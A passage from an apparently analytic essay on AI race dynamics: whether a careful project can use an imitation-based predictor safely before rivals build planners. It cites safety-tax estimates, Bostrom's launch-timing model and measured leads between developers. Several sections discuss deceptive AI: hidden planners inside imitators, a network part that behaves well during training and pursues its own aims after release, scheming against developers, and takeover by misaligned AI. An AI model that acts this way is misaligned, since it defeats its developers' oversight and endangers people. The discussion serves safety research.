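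*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests whether reinforcement learning adds ability or just makes existing ability more reliable. It compares an agent trained for about 55 hours on a single GPU with its base model on 100 problems, with up to 64 attempts at each. If the base model caught up when given enough attempts, the training would only have made success more frequent. On one category of problems, the gap instead widened as the number of attempts grew. The experiment was tiny by industrial standards, so it shows that training can add ability but not how much of a leading model's ability comes from such training.

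R1's uneven results support a larger *d*. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, but on a set of real software repairs the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to a shortage of training data for engineering tasks. The cheap training step helped much less with practical work than with exam questions, and taking over the world would presumably be more like practical work.

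Even if *d* is large, the training may not take long. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of separate attempts at tasks, which can run side by side, so a rival with more processors can finish sooner. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Training on tasks that take days to attempt would be harder to speed up.

A large *d* also has a drawback for the careful project. If the step is long because reinforcement learning supplies abilities that the predictor lacks, a project that refuses to take the step lacks them too, so it would have more time but a weaker system.

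### Whether imitation is enough

How much weaker depends on whether imitation can reach the abilities that matter. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that existing language models optimise mainly by imitating people who optimise. The easiest way to get such a model to solve a hard problem is to have it continue a text as a person solving the problem would. The model picks up planning from people's writing and does not have to plan in order to predict them. Christiano took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that systems that predict people well in order to pursue their own goals would arrive later than one might have thought. He added that imitation could produce superhuman results, for example by running imitations of people very fast, which is roughly what Cohen had in mind.

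Critics reply that a person can spend years working out something new, and that a system trained to copy the results would not acquire the process that produced them. It is easy to copy AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, at a given strength. The critics propose a harder test, in which a network is trained on records of AlphaZero improving from beginner to grandmaster and must then, with no further training, continue the improvement until it is far better than any person. They are confident that it would fail. Defenders of imitation think that a good enough imitation of a learner should also learn, so a future system could pass the test if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

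The obvious remedy, training an imitator further with rewards, would produce something that is no longer purely an imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe would no longer cover it. One critic imagines a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If its developer then trains it to maximise the score, the kindness soon disappears.

DeepSeek agreed with the critics when it trained R1-Zero, arguing that copying human reasoning limits a model to what its human examples can teach. R1-Zero's results fit this view, and they also mean that Christiano's description no longer fully covers the leading models. But DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning produced by its own reinforcement-trained model, and used them to train smaller models by imitation, which improved those models' reasoning. Imitation can evidently pass on abilities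 that reinforcement learning has found, though a careful project that copied a planner would have to ask whether it was also copying the planner's aims.

Xiaomi's figures show how far a model can get before large-scale reinforcement learning. Pro scored 58.4 on a test of long software tasks at the start of that stage and 72.6 at the end. Most of its final score was therefore there already, after pretraining, further training on records of agents at work, and a short round of training on examples. (Some of those records may have come from models that had themselves learned from rewards.)

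Cohen's plan relies on running many imitations at high speed. The limits of imitation would therefore make the plan fail only if stopping a planner takes discoveries that people could not make in the time available.

### No present model is a perfect predictor

In the idealised argument, the predictor has already learned what it needs to know about people. Real predictors are much worse than this. V3's base model got about one AIME problem in six right, and much of the reinforcement learning served to make up for its weakness at mathematics. The measured *d* therefore includes the training needed to improve a mediocre predictor as well as the training needed to give it a goal. A near-perfect predictor would not need most of the first kind of training, and *d* could be far smaller than any figure in the table.

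R1 also differs from AIXI, which compares the consequences of every possible course of action. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned rewards in training, whether or not the model predicts the consequences of that output. A high math score is therefore weak evidence about how close a system is to planning a takeover.

The boundary between the two stages is also unclear in practice. DeepSeek made V3.2 by pretraining an earlier model further before the second stage, and Xiaomi's training on records of agents falls between pretraining and reinforcement learning. There may be no clear date when the predictor is finished and the rival's extra *d* begins. A careful project could find out how much reinforcement learning its own predictor needs by trying it, but doing so would mean building the kind of agent it had decided not to build.

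## Why safe use takes longer, and how much time it needs

A reckless project may need only days or weeks to turn its predictor into a planner, so *p* in the condition s < L + p could be close to zero. The careful project's time, *s*, is likely to be much longer because, once its predictor works, it has to gather examples from people, test the system and fix any problems. Its final system may also be less useful than the reckless project's.

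### Where the time goes

The safety tax has four main parts, and extra labour shortens some of them much more than others.

| Part of the tax | What extra staff, computers or AI labour can do | What still has to happen in order |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and answers from people | Record many households at once | A job that takes six months takes six months to record |
| Weaker performance | Run more copies to make up for slowness | A person has to read one answer before asking the next question |
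| Study and testing | Write tests and run them side by side | The model has to exist first, and people have to understand the results |
| Repair | Try several fixes at once | Each fix changes the model, so the project has to test it again |

Suppose *a* is the number of months of work that extra labour can speed up, *b* is the number that it can't, and *k* is the speed-up. The total is then

$$s=b+\frac{a}{k}.$$

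In the earlier example, a careful project had six months before its rival had a planner, and a safe use that took nine months came too late. If labour can speed up six of those nine months, working three times as fast cuts the total to five months, and the project finishes with a month to spare. Working ten times as fast cuts it to 3.6 months, but no speed-up can bring it below three, because labour can't shorten the other three months.

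*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft safety plan for AI companies, places the start of transformative AI at roughly a threefold speed-up. That figure is for AI research labour in general, so safety work might speed up by more or less. But according to the roadmap, *b* will probably be large. If a model might be deceiving its developers, its research could look right but be wrong, so people would have to understand each result before relying on it. Smarter models would then produce results faster than people could check them, and the project would have to slow the models down. AI labour would help most once the project could trust it, but establishing that trust is a large part of the safety work.

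Repair is harder to schedule than the other parts because nobody knows how many rounds it will take. Anthropic has described an approach called Bumpers, in which developers who see substantial warning signs of misalignment go back to an earlier step and try again. Anthropic hopes, but says it is not certain, that the warning signs will disappear after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that reaches this point is very likely to be safe in the relevant sense.

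The time needed depends heavily on the number of rounds. Suppose each round tests one fix and takes three weeks. If half of all fixes work, the project can expect two rounds, or six weeks. If only one in ten works, it can expect ten rounds, or 30 weeks. Testing five different fixes in each round would cut the 30 weeks to about seven if the fixes succeed or fail independently, but would save no time if they all fail for the same reason. A fix could also remove the warning signs but leave the problem, in which case the project would finish early by mistake.

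### Cost in training and cost in use

Safety work can make a system slower to build, less useful once built, or both. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assesses these two problems separately. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing its entire lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is also quite safe, but changes nothing. A proposal that fails either test likewise does little good, however safe it is.

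In 2020 Hubinger thought that imitating human language would probably be competitive to train for work that is mainly thinking, such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He also thought reinforcement learning might be much more expensive than language modelling, because an agent has to generate its own data by acting and learns little from each attempt. This would have given imitators an advantage. DeepSeek's later figures for R1 suggest that the advantage is small in mathematics and programming, since the second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, cost about a twentieth of the first. Hubinger also allowed that nothing powerful might work without reinforcement learning, in which case the lower cost of imitation would hardly matter.

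One of his proposals, *imitative amplification*, is meant to use imitation to produce a model that can do more than a single person. A person answers questions with the help of a model. The developers train the model to imitate the answers the person gives with its help, give the improved model back to the person, and repeat. Ideally, the result would act like a huge tree of people consulting one another. This works as long as people can always break a problem they can't solve into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no amount of consultation produces, the system will fail at them.

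The method also takes time because each round needs examples made with the previous round's model, so the rounds can't all run at once. The model can answer in the person's place when it is confident, which reduces human labour. But Hubinger's version also requires someone to inspect the model for deception whenever the model it is learning to imitate changes. If training produces models that are too opaque to inspect, the inspection might never succeed, and the project would use up its whole lead waiting.

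A plain question-answering system takes less training, since a model that predicts text can already answer questions to some extent. Most of the delay comes later, when people have to act on the answers. Suppose the system takes a minute to answer and a person takes an hour to decide what to do. Making the system ten times faster cuts the total from 61 minutes to just over 60. A planner that acts on its own conclusions avoids that hour. The hour matters little in medical research, where experiments take months anyway, but it could be far too long for stopping a hostile planner on a computer network.

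*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious question answerer called *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories to explain its data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty, so the system can give weight to several theories instead of relying on one. Its purpose is to explain the world, and it has no goals to pursue in it.

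Scientist AI would cost more to train than an ordinary question answerer. Developers already know how to build strong text predictors, but a project that chose Scientist AI would also have to make a less established method work at the same scale, and any time this took would shorten its lead.

According to the paper, some developers will probably build agents anyway. It suggests using Scientist AI, which does not itself act, to help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and as a guardrail that judges whether an agent's proposed action is too risky to allow. But a guardrail restrains only the agents of developers who install it, and the reckless project in the original argument would not install one. Scientist AI would have to help against that project in some other way, such as by speeding up research on defences.

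### Whether imitation makes most of the checks unnecessary

Safe use would take much less extra time if a project could be confident in advance that its system was safe. Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to imitate people would be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person in both respects. Training pushes an imitator as hard as possible towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who thinks the result would be extinction has to explain in detail how the training went wrong.

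The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one such explanation, in which the imitator contains a hidden planner. He argued that a very good predictor may need a part that decides where to direct its attention. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately, and it could do this better if it controlled all the world's computers.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation it belongs to. It may know a great deal about the Earth, because it helps to predict people who live there. But to plan a takeover, it would also need a theory of how its choices affect the Earth. The simpler theory, that its choices affect only the current calculation, fits everything it has observed and is enough for its job.

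Yudkowsky also argued that a system that can imitate a person planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it would contain some planning, but point out that making a plan doesn't carry it out. If the system simulates someone planning to order computer parts, the simulated emails sit in memory until something sends them. It also needs to simulate only ordinary human planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, and doesn't involve seizing all the world's resources to ensure success.

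A third argument adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. A neural network might develop a part with its own aims, which imitates people faithfully during training so that the developers have no reason to change it, and then pursues those aims after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that throughout training, this part's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training the network to predict better should gradually remove this part and free its capacity for something else.

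They are less sure of this argument than of their others because it depends on how developers build the network. If the same parameters both imitate people and decide whether to do so, it is harder to show that training would remove the unwanted part. They call the argument strong grounds for doubting the danger, but not proof. Unfortunately, this is the argument that most directly concerns the neural networks a careful project would train.

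In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano raises a simpler objection that involves no hidden planner. He imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

A robot that always knocks the blocks over matches the person some of the time, because the person does this in one trial out of 20. A robot that always stacks them slowly never matches the person, who never takes ten seconds. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot that always fails is the better imitator, so training for similarity selects it even though everyone would prefer the slow robot that succeeds.

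So an imitator that can't match people exactly isn't guaranteed to do only what they would do. This doesn't show that it would be dangerous, and a robot dropping blocks is far less serious than human extinction. Cohen and Hutter's claim is about advanced imitators that imitate well, but a project with rivals close behind may have to use its imitator before it is that good. The project would then need to test where the imitator departs from human behaviour and whether the departures matter.

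Christiano thinks it is most sensible to return to maximisation, for example by training the system to score well with a person who rates its actions. That would probably fix the robot, but the safety argument for imitation would no longer apply. Cohen and Hutter say that the risk from agents trained to be as competent as possible and to plan over the long term is in "stark contrast" to the risk from imitators.

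If Cohen and Hutter are right, the extra safety work *t* in the earlier break-even formula is small, and the careful project could skip most of the search for hidden planners. That would reduce *s*, but it would lower only two of the four parts of the tax. The project would still have to pay for the households and accept a system that may do less than its rival's.

### The tax at different levels of capability

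A weak system needs few precautions because it could do little harm even if it tried. The AI2040 roadmap applies this reasoning to the years before the threefold speed-up, when models pose no major existential risk directly but also aren't much help with safety research. Around the threefold point, models become capable enough that *scheming*, or secretly working against their developers, is a serious concern, and they also become very useful for safety work.

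This suggests that the tax may rise when the project has to start ruling out deception by capable models, then fall if the project can eventually trust them to do the safety work. The fall is less certain than the rise because it depends on the project succeeding. The dangerous period is in between, when the systems are strong enough to need careful checking but people still have to do much of it. A project that enters this period with a two-month lead could be overtaken before the tax starts to fall.

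Bostrom (2026) quantifies a similar idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that safety research speeds up once the system being studied exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself and use it to help with the research. Progress later slows again because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

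In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years, and only 20% after 6.3 years.

If progress follows this pattern, even a short lead is valuable. A project that can take three and a half months gets nearly two-thirds of the reduction it would get from 1.3 years. But it must still have those months when the system arrives, because using them earlier, while only weaker systems exist, would improve safety much less. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the pattern, and nobody has measured them.

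How much the safe method slows a developer down also affects what other developers will do. If the delay is small, the roadmap suggests, the leader could give the method to its competitors, who would have little reason to refuse it. If the delay is large, developers who are racing hard will turn the method down, and a leader that accepts too much delay for safety could lose its place to them.

### How much time people think it takes

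Several people have estimated the time for safety work, though most estimate how much time a project might get rather than how much it needs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they need. With strong international cooperation, there could be ten years for safety work. If only the US government acts, there could be one to three years. If it is up to one company, the time available is that company's lead, which he puts at two to nine months. In the worst of the four cases, a small team with limited computing power works inside a company that largely doesn't share its concerns.

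The roadmap is based on a similar plan, in which one company has a lead of one to twelve months. The company would spend most of that lead on a pause, when it would stop making its AI more capable and work on making it trustworthy. The AI would then take over managing further development. The company needs to keep part of its lead for this later stage, because the AI would still have competitors and need time to build its successors safely.

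It says that the most likely outcome of this plan is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because there isn't enough time to reach a high degree of safety. Other estimates depend on cooperation or on different technology. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers a careful developer called Magma, which might aim, for example, for a coordinated pause of more than four months.

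| Estimate | Time | What the time is for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A | 10 years | Extensive safety work and slower AI development | Strong international cooperation |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | Focused safety work | The US government secures the time |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | Safety work and a rapid handover to AI | The leading company uses its own lead |
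| AI2040 roadmap | 1–12 months | Mostly a pause before the handover | A responsible company is ahead |
| Redwood Research | More than 4 months | A pause | Leading developers coordinate |
| AI2040 roadmap | 3–5 years | Emulating human brains | Powerful AI and a massive, well-funded effort |
| Bostrom | 1.3 years | More safety work before release | A 50% initial risk and progress that slows down |

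A brain emulation would be a far more literal copy of a person than Cohen's imitator, which learns only from what people type. It might let people work at the speed of AI without trusting an AI's judgement. The roadmap gives its time estimate for brain emulation with very low confidence, counts from the arrival of fairly powerful AI, and assumes spending that could reach trillions of dollars. It calls the idea almost hopeless for a company relying only on its own lead.

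Bostrom asks something else, namely how long people alive today should want to wait. Waiting makes AI safer, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime, and he assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, m₀ is today's yearly death rate, set at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. The initial risk of catastrophe is p₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is

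$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, he recommends launching at once. Otherwise, he recommends waiting until the added safety from a little more delay no longer makes up for the deaths during that delay.

If the initial risk is 50% and halves every year, *r* is 0.69 and the expression in brackets is about 14.8. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then gives a best wait of 3.9 years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the remaining risk is almost 19%. If it falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model, even with the risk still at 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

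The wait of 1.3 years in the table comes from the scenario in which progress starts fast and slows down. That version also gives less weight to distant years and to additions to an already long life. After that wait, the project launches with a 26% chance of killing everyone. With an initial risk of 80%, the best wait is 6.3 years and the remaining risk is about 32%. Few people would call either system safe. Bostrom argues that the gamble may be worth taking for people who will otherwise die within a few decades. He leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

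The time needed therefore depends heavily on how much risk the developer will accept. Bostrom's figure of 1.3 years is based on an initial risk of 50% and slowing progress in safety research. Under the same assumptions, getting the risk down to 10% would take about 41 years, and getting it down to 1% would take about 155.

None of these estimates, including Bostrom's, is based on a validated measure of when a system is safe enough. A developer can count the tests its model has passed, but nobody knows how to convert that count into a probability of catastrophe. A company that says it needs six months is judging how its research will go, and another company could look at the same model and say two months or five years.

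Bostrom's paper also shows how little a developer might learn from a simple test. He models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Such tests would quickly expose a terrible system. But a developer that initially considered a 10% risk and a 20% risk equally likely would need to see about 20 passes in a row to favour 10% by ten to one, assuming the risk stayed the same throughout. Even a system with a 10% risk would pass 20 times in a row only about one time in eight.

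Testing can still save time, because a developer that sees good results can stop waiting. In one of the paper's scenarios, testing cuts the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the delay from 3.9 years to just over five, because the developer keeps working after seeing bad results. A developer with a rival four months behind could get the same bad results but would not have the extra year to keep working.

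## How long leads are and how rivals close them

Some AI developers are roughly four months behind the leader. Researchers have measured the gaps between developers in several ways, and their results range from a few weeks to about eight months. The shortest figures come from rankings and don't measure a lead.

### Time at the top of a ranking

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, called item response theory, comes from the study of exams. It treats models as students and uses all the results together to estimate how able each model is and how hard each test is, so it can compare models that took different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

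$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 more models took the top place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts every new top score, however small the improvement, even when a company overtakes its own model. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

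Leads are much longer when measured by company instead of by model. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024 and for 216 days from April 2025, with Google ahead for about three weeks in between.

These periods aren't leads either. OpenAI stayed at the top for most of 2025 because it kept releasing better models, but xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3 after only 84 days. To measure a lead, one has to take a model that reached the top and find the first model from another developer that scored at least as well. Epoch AI's scores and dates give these results:

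| Leading model | First rival to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | OpenAI's o1-mini | 84 days |
| OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | OpenAI's o3 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | xAI's Grok 4 | 84 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
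| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |

The median lead is 84 days, or about 2.8 months. Each score is uncertain by several points, so any one of these leads could be weeks longer or shorter.

### Followers further back

All the companies in the table are American. Chinese developers are further behind. According to Epoch AI, their lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a smaller developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, puts its model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

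Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the leading models and have scored 8 points lower on average, according to Epoch AI. But the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI), so an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. One of the strongest open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher seven months earlier. Four months is therefore at the low end of what the data support.

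The choice of tests affects the measured lead even more. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train for them.

The measured gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends on the test. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test can't show how far apart the best models are when they score close to full marks.

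One reason to be wary of gaps given in percentages is that they don't show how long the remaining gap will take to close. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

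The tests most relevant to the argument about preemption measure dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

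Followers still trail the newest models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 was still catching up with models from before those jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 known weaknesses in browser software, while the best models did so on about 20.

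The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first had the capabilities the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capabilities. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Looking forward, scaling01 extended past trends to estimate that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its announcement. A careful project deciding how to use a new predictor needs to know the forward-looking gap, but can only estimate it until the rival catches up.

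### What release dates hide

Almost all these measurements use release dates, so they can miss an internal lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. So when Google took the top place in March 2025, OpenAI already had some version of the model that would overtake it.

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though possibly not to the final version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ECI score, on 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which is at nearly the same level, on 23 April, 47 days before Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's earliest known internal use of such a model was 58 days before OpenAI's release, but the date OpenAI first used its own model internally isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which company was first.

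The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind. Its author's personal estimate adds about two months, for a gap of 8 or 9, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Transformer noted that DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. A developer that releases models this way has less reason to delay them.

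### What the months are worth

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. On software tasks it has been doubling about every four months. A lead of *L* months is then worth a factor of

$$2^{L/4}.$$

With a four-month lead, a developer's model can do tasks twice as long as a rival's model can. The factor rises to 3.4 with a seven-month lead and 4.8 with a nine-month lead. If the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, a rival seven months behind can do tasks of just under five hours. These factors describe software work and don't measure how much better the leader would be at stopping a rival.

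The compute ratio, *f*, varies far more between pairs of developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. AI Futures Project uses a US-to-China ratio of about five. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and that sanctions have made their computing about 60% more expensive.

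Epoch AI's figures suggest that GPT-5 took about seven times as much computing to train as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Grok 4 seems to have taken over seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored three points lower.

If the strongest reckless project is Chinese, *f* might be between 5 and 16. If it is another leading American company, *f* could be close to 1. A careful project with Anthropic's 2025 budget would have had a ratio below 1 against a reckless project with OpenAI's budget.

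### How followers catch up

Chinese developers are closer to the leader than would be expected from their computing power alone, partly because a follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. The catch-up method that has attracted most attention is *distillation*, which Toner (2026) described in testimony to a US Senate committee as prompting one model to produce outputs that can then serve as training data for another. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on programming tasks, and Alibaba later ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

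These accusations come from a competitor. A commentary in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Interconnected's author, who has visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objects to blaming China as a whole for what Anthropic alleged about three companies.

A follower doesn't need much data to distill a leader's model. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Anthropic's models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that, over a wide range of abilities, distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The follower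 probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and it can't use distillation to overtake the leader.

Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the follower needs only the model's outputs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled a model, others can distill from that developer's model. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling access.

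Companies have tried to make distillation harder while still selling access. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers offer access through other countries, and a follower can train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a follower can still see the commands a model gives to a customer's computer, train on them, and run the resulting code to check that it works.

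Followers can also copy published methods, or work out unpublished ones from a few clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Knowing that something is possible saves a lot of time. But a follower that understood a new method the day it came out would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so even with copying, they have still had to do most of the research.

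Developers that wait also pay less for training data and practice environments. Suppliers charge leading developers high prices for new ones, then often sell them more widely for far less a few months later. In a ChinaTalk example, one of two identical developers waits and pays a tenth of the price, so it gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

Staff moving between companies is less clearly an advantage for followers, because people also move from followers to the leader. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a careful company with less money than its reckless rival might lose people faster than it gains them.

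Theft could close a gap much faster. A rival that stole a model's weights would have that model immediately, without paying to train it. American companies have spent heavily on preventing this. A stolen research secret would save less time because the rival would still have to train a model with it. Neither kind of theft would supply the computers needed to run many copies.

Access to chips affects every other way of closing a lead, since even a company that distils a rival's model has to train its own. Chinese companies get American chips by smuggling them and by renting them in data centres abroad, and governments may block both. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that export controls and measures against distillation could together produce a gap of up to nine months. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in both could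 secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It would benefit commercially from such a policy, so its estimate deserves more caution than the others.

### How long the lead would be without copying

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. This relies heavily on IFP's calculation, which starts from the sixteenfold difference in computing power and the past relation between computing and capability. Sixteen is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months makes each doubling worth 3.25 months:

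$$L_0=3.25\,\log_2 f.$$

IFP estimates that distillation lets followers make up about half of the 13-month lead, leaving 6.5 months. This has the same effect as giving them four times as much computing power, which is in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. The remaining lead also agrees with the measured gap, but the evidence for how much distillation saves comes mostly from experiments with R1.

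The answer depends heavily on *f*. With a ratio of 10, the same formula gives a lead of 10.8 months before any copying, so copying would account for only 4.3 months, the difference from the measured 6.5. With AI Futures Project's ratio of 5, the lead before copying is 7.5 months, and copying would account for only one month. AI Futures Project expects a gap of 3 to 6 months and attributes it partly to both countries' chips being divided among many companies.

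The two hidden months also affect the estimate of how much following helps rivals. If the true gap is 8.5 months and IFP's figure of 13 months without following is right, following shortens the lead by 4.5 months, not 6.5. For the reduction to be 6.5 months, the lead without following would have to be about 15 months.

America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady gap since early 2025 is evidence of repeated distillation. But a constant compute ratio would produce the same pattern. If each doubling of compute is worth a fixed number of months and *f* stays the same, the follower stays the same number of months behind without copying anything. Epoch AI thinks the overall difference in computing power probably hasn't changed much, so the steady gap doesn't show how much copying matters.

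If followers lost access to American models, they would probably also adapt by doing more of their own research, and would later discover for themselves some of what they now copy. Thirteen months is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate of the lead a careful project would get by restricting access to its model.

### Measured leads and the break-even values

In the earlier formula, a compute ratio of *f* gives a lead of h(1 − 1/f) in building the predictor. Turning this round gives the ratio that would produce a measured lead *L*:

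$$f_{\text{eq}}=\frac{h}{h-L}.$$

The table uses the same invented figures as before, with *h* at 10 months and *d* at 1 month. It assumes that the leads measured on existing models also hold for the predictor. The last column is for a rival that can build its planner with a rougher model of people, which takes it six months instead of ten.

| Strongest reckless project | Lead | Equivalent f | Time before it has a planner | Time if it needs only a rough model |
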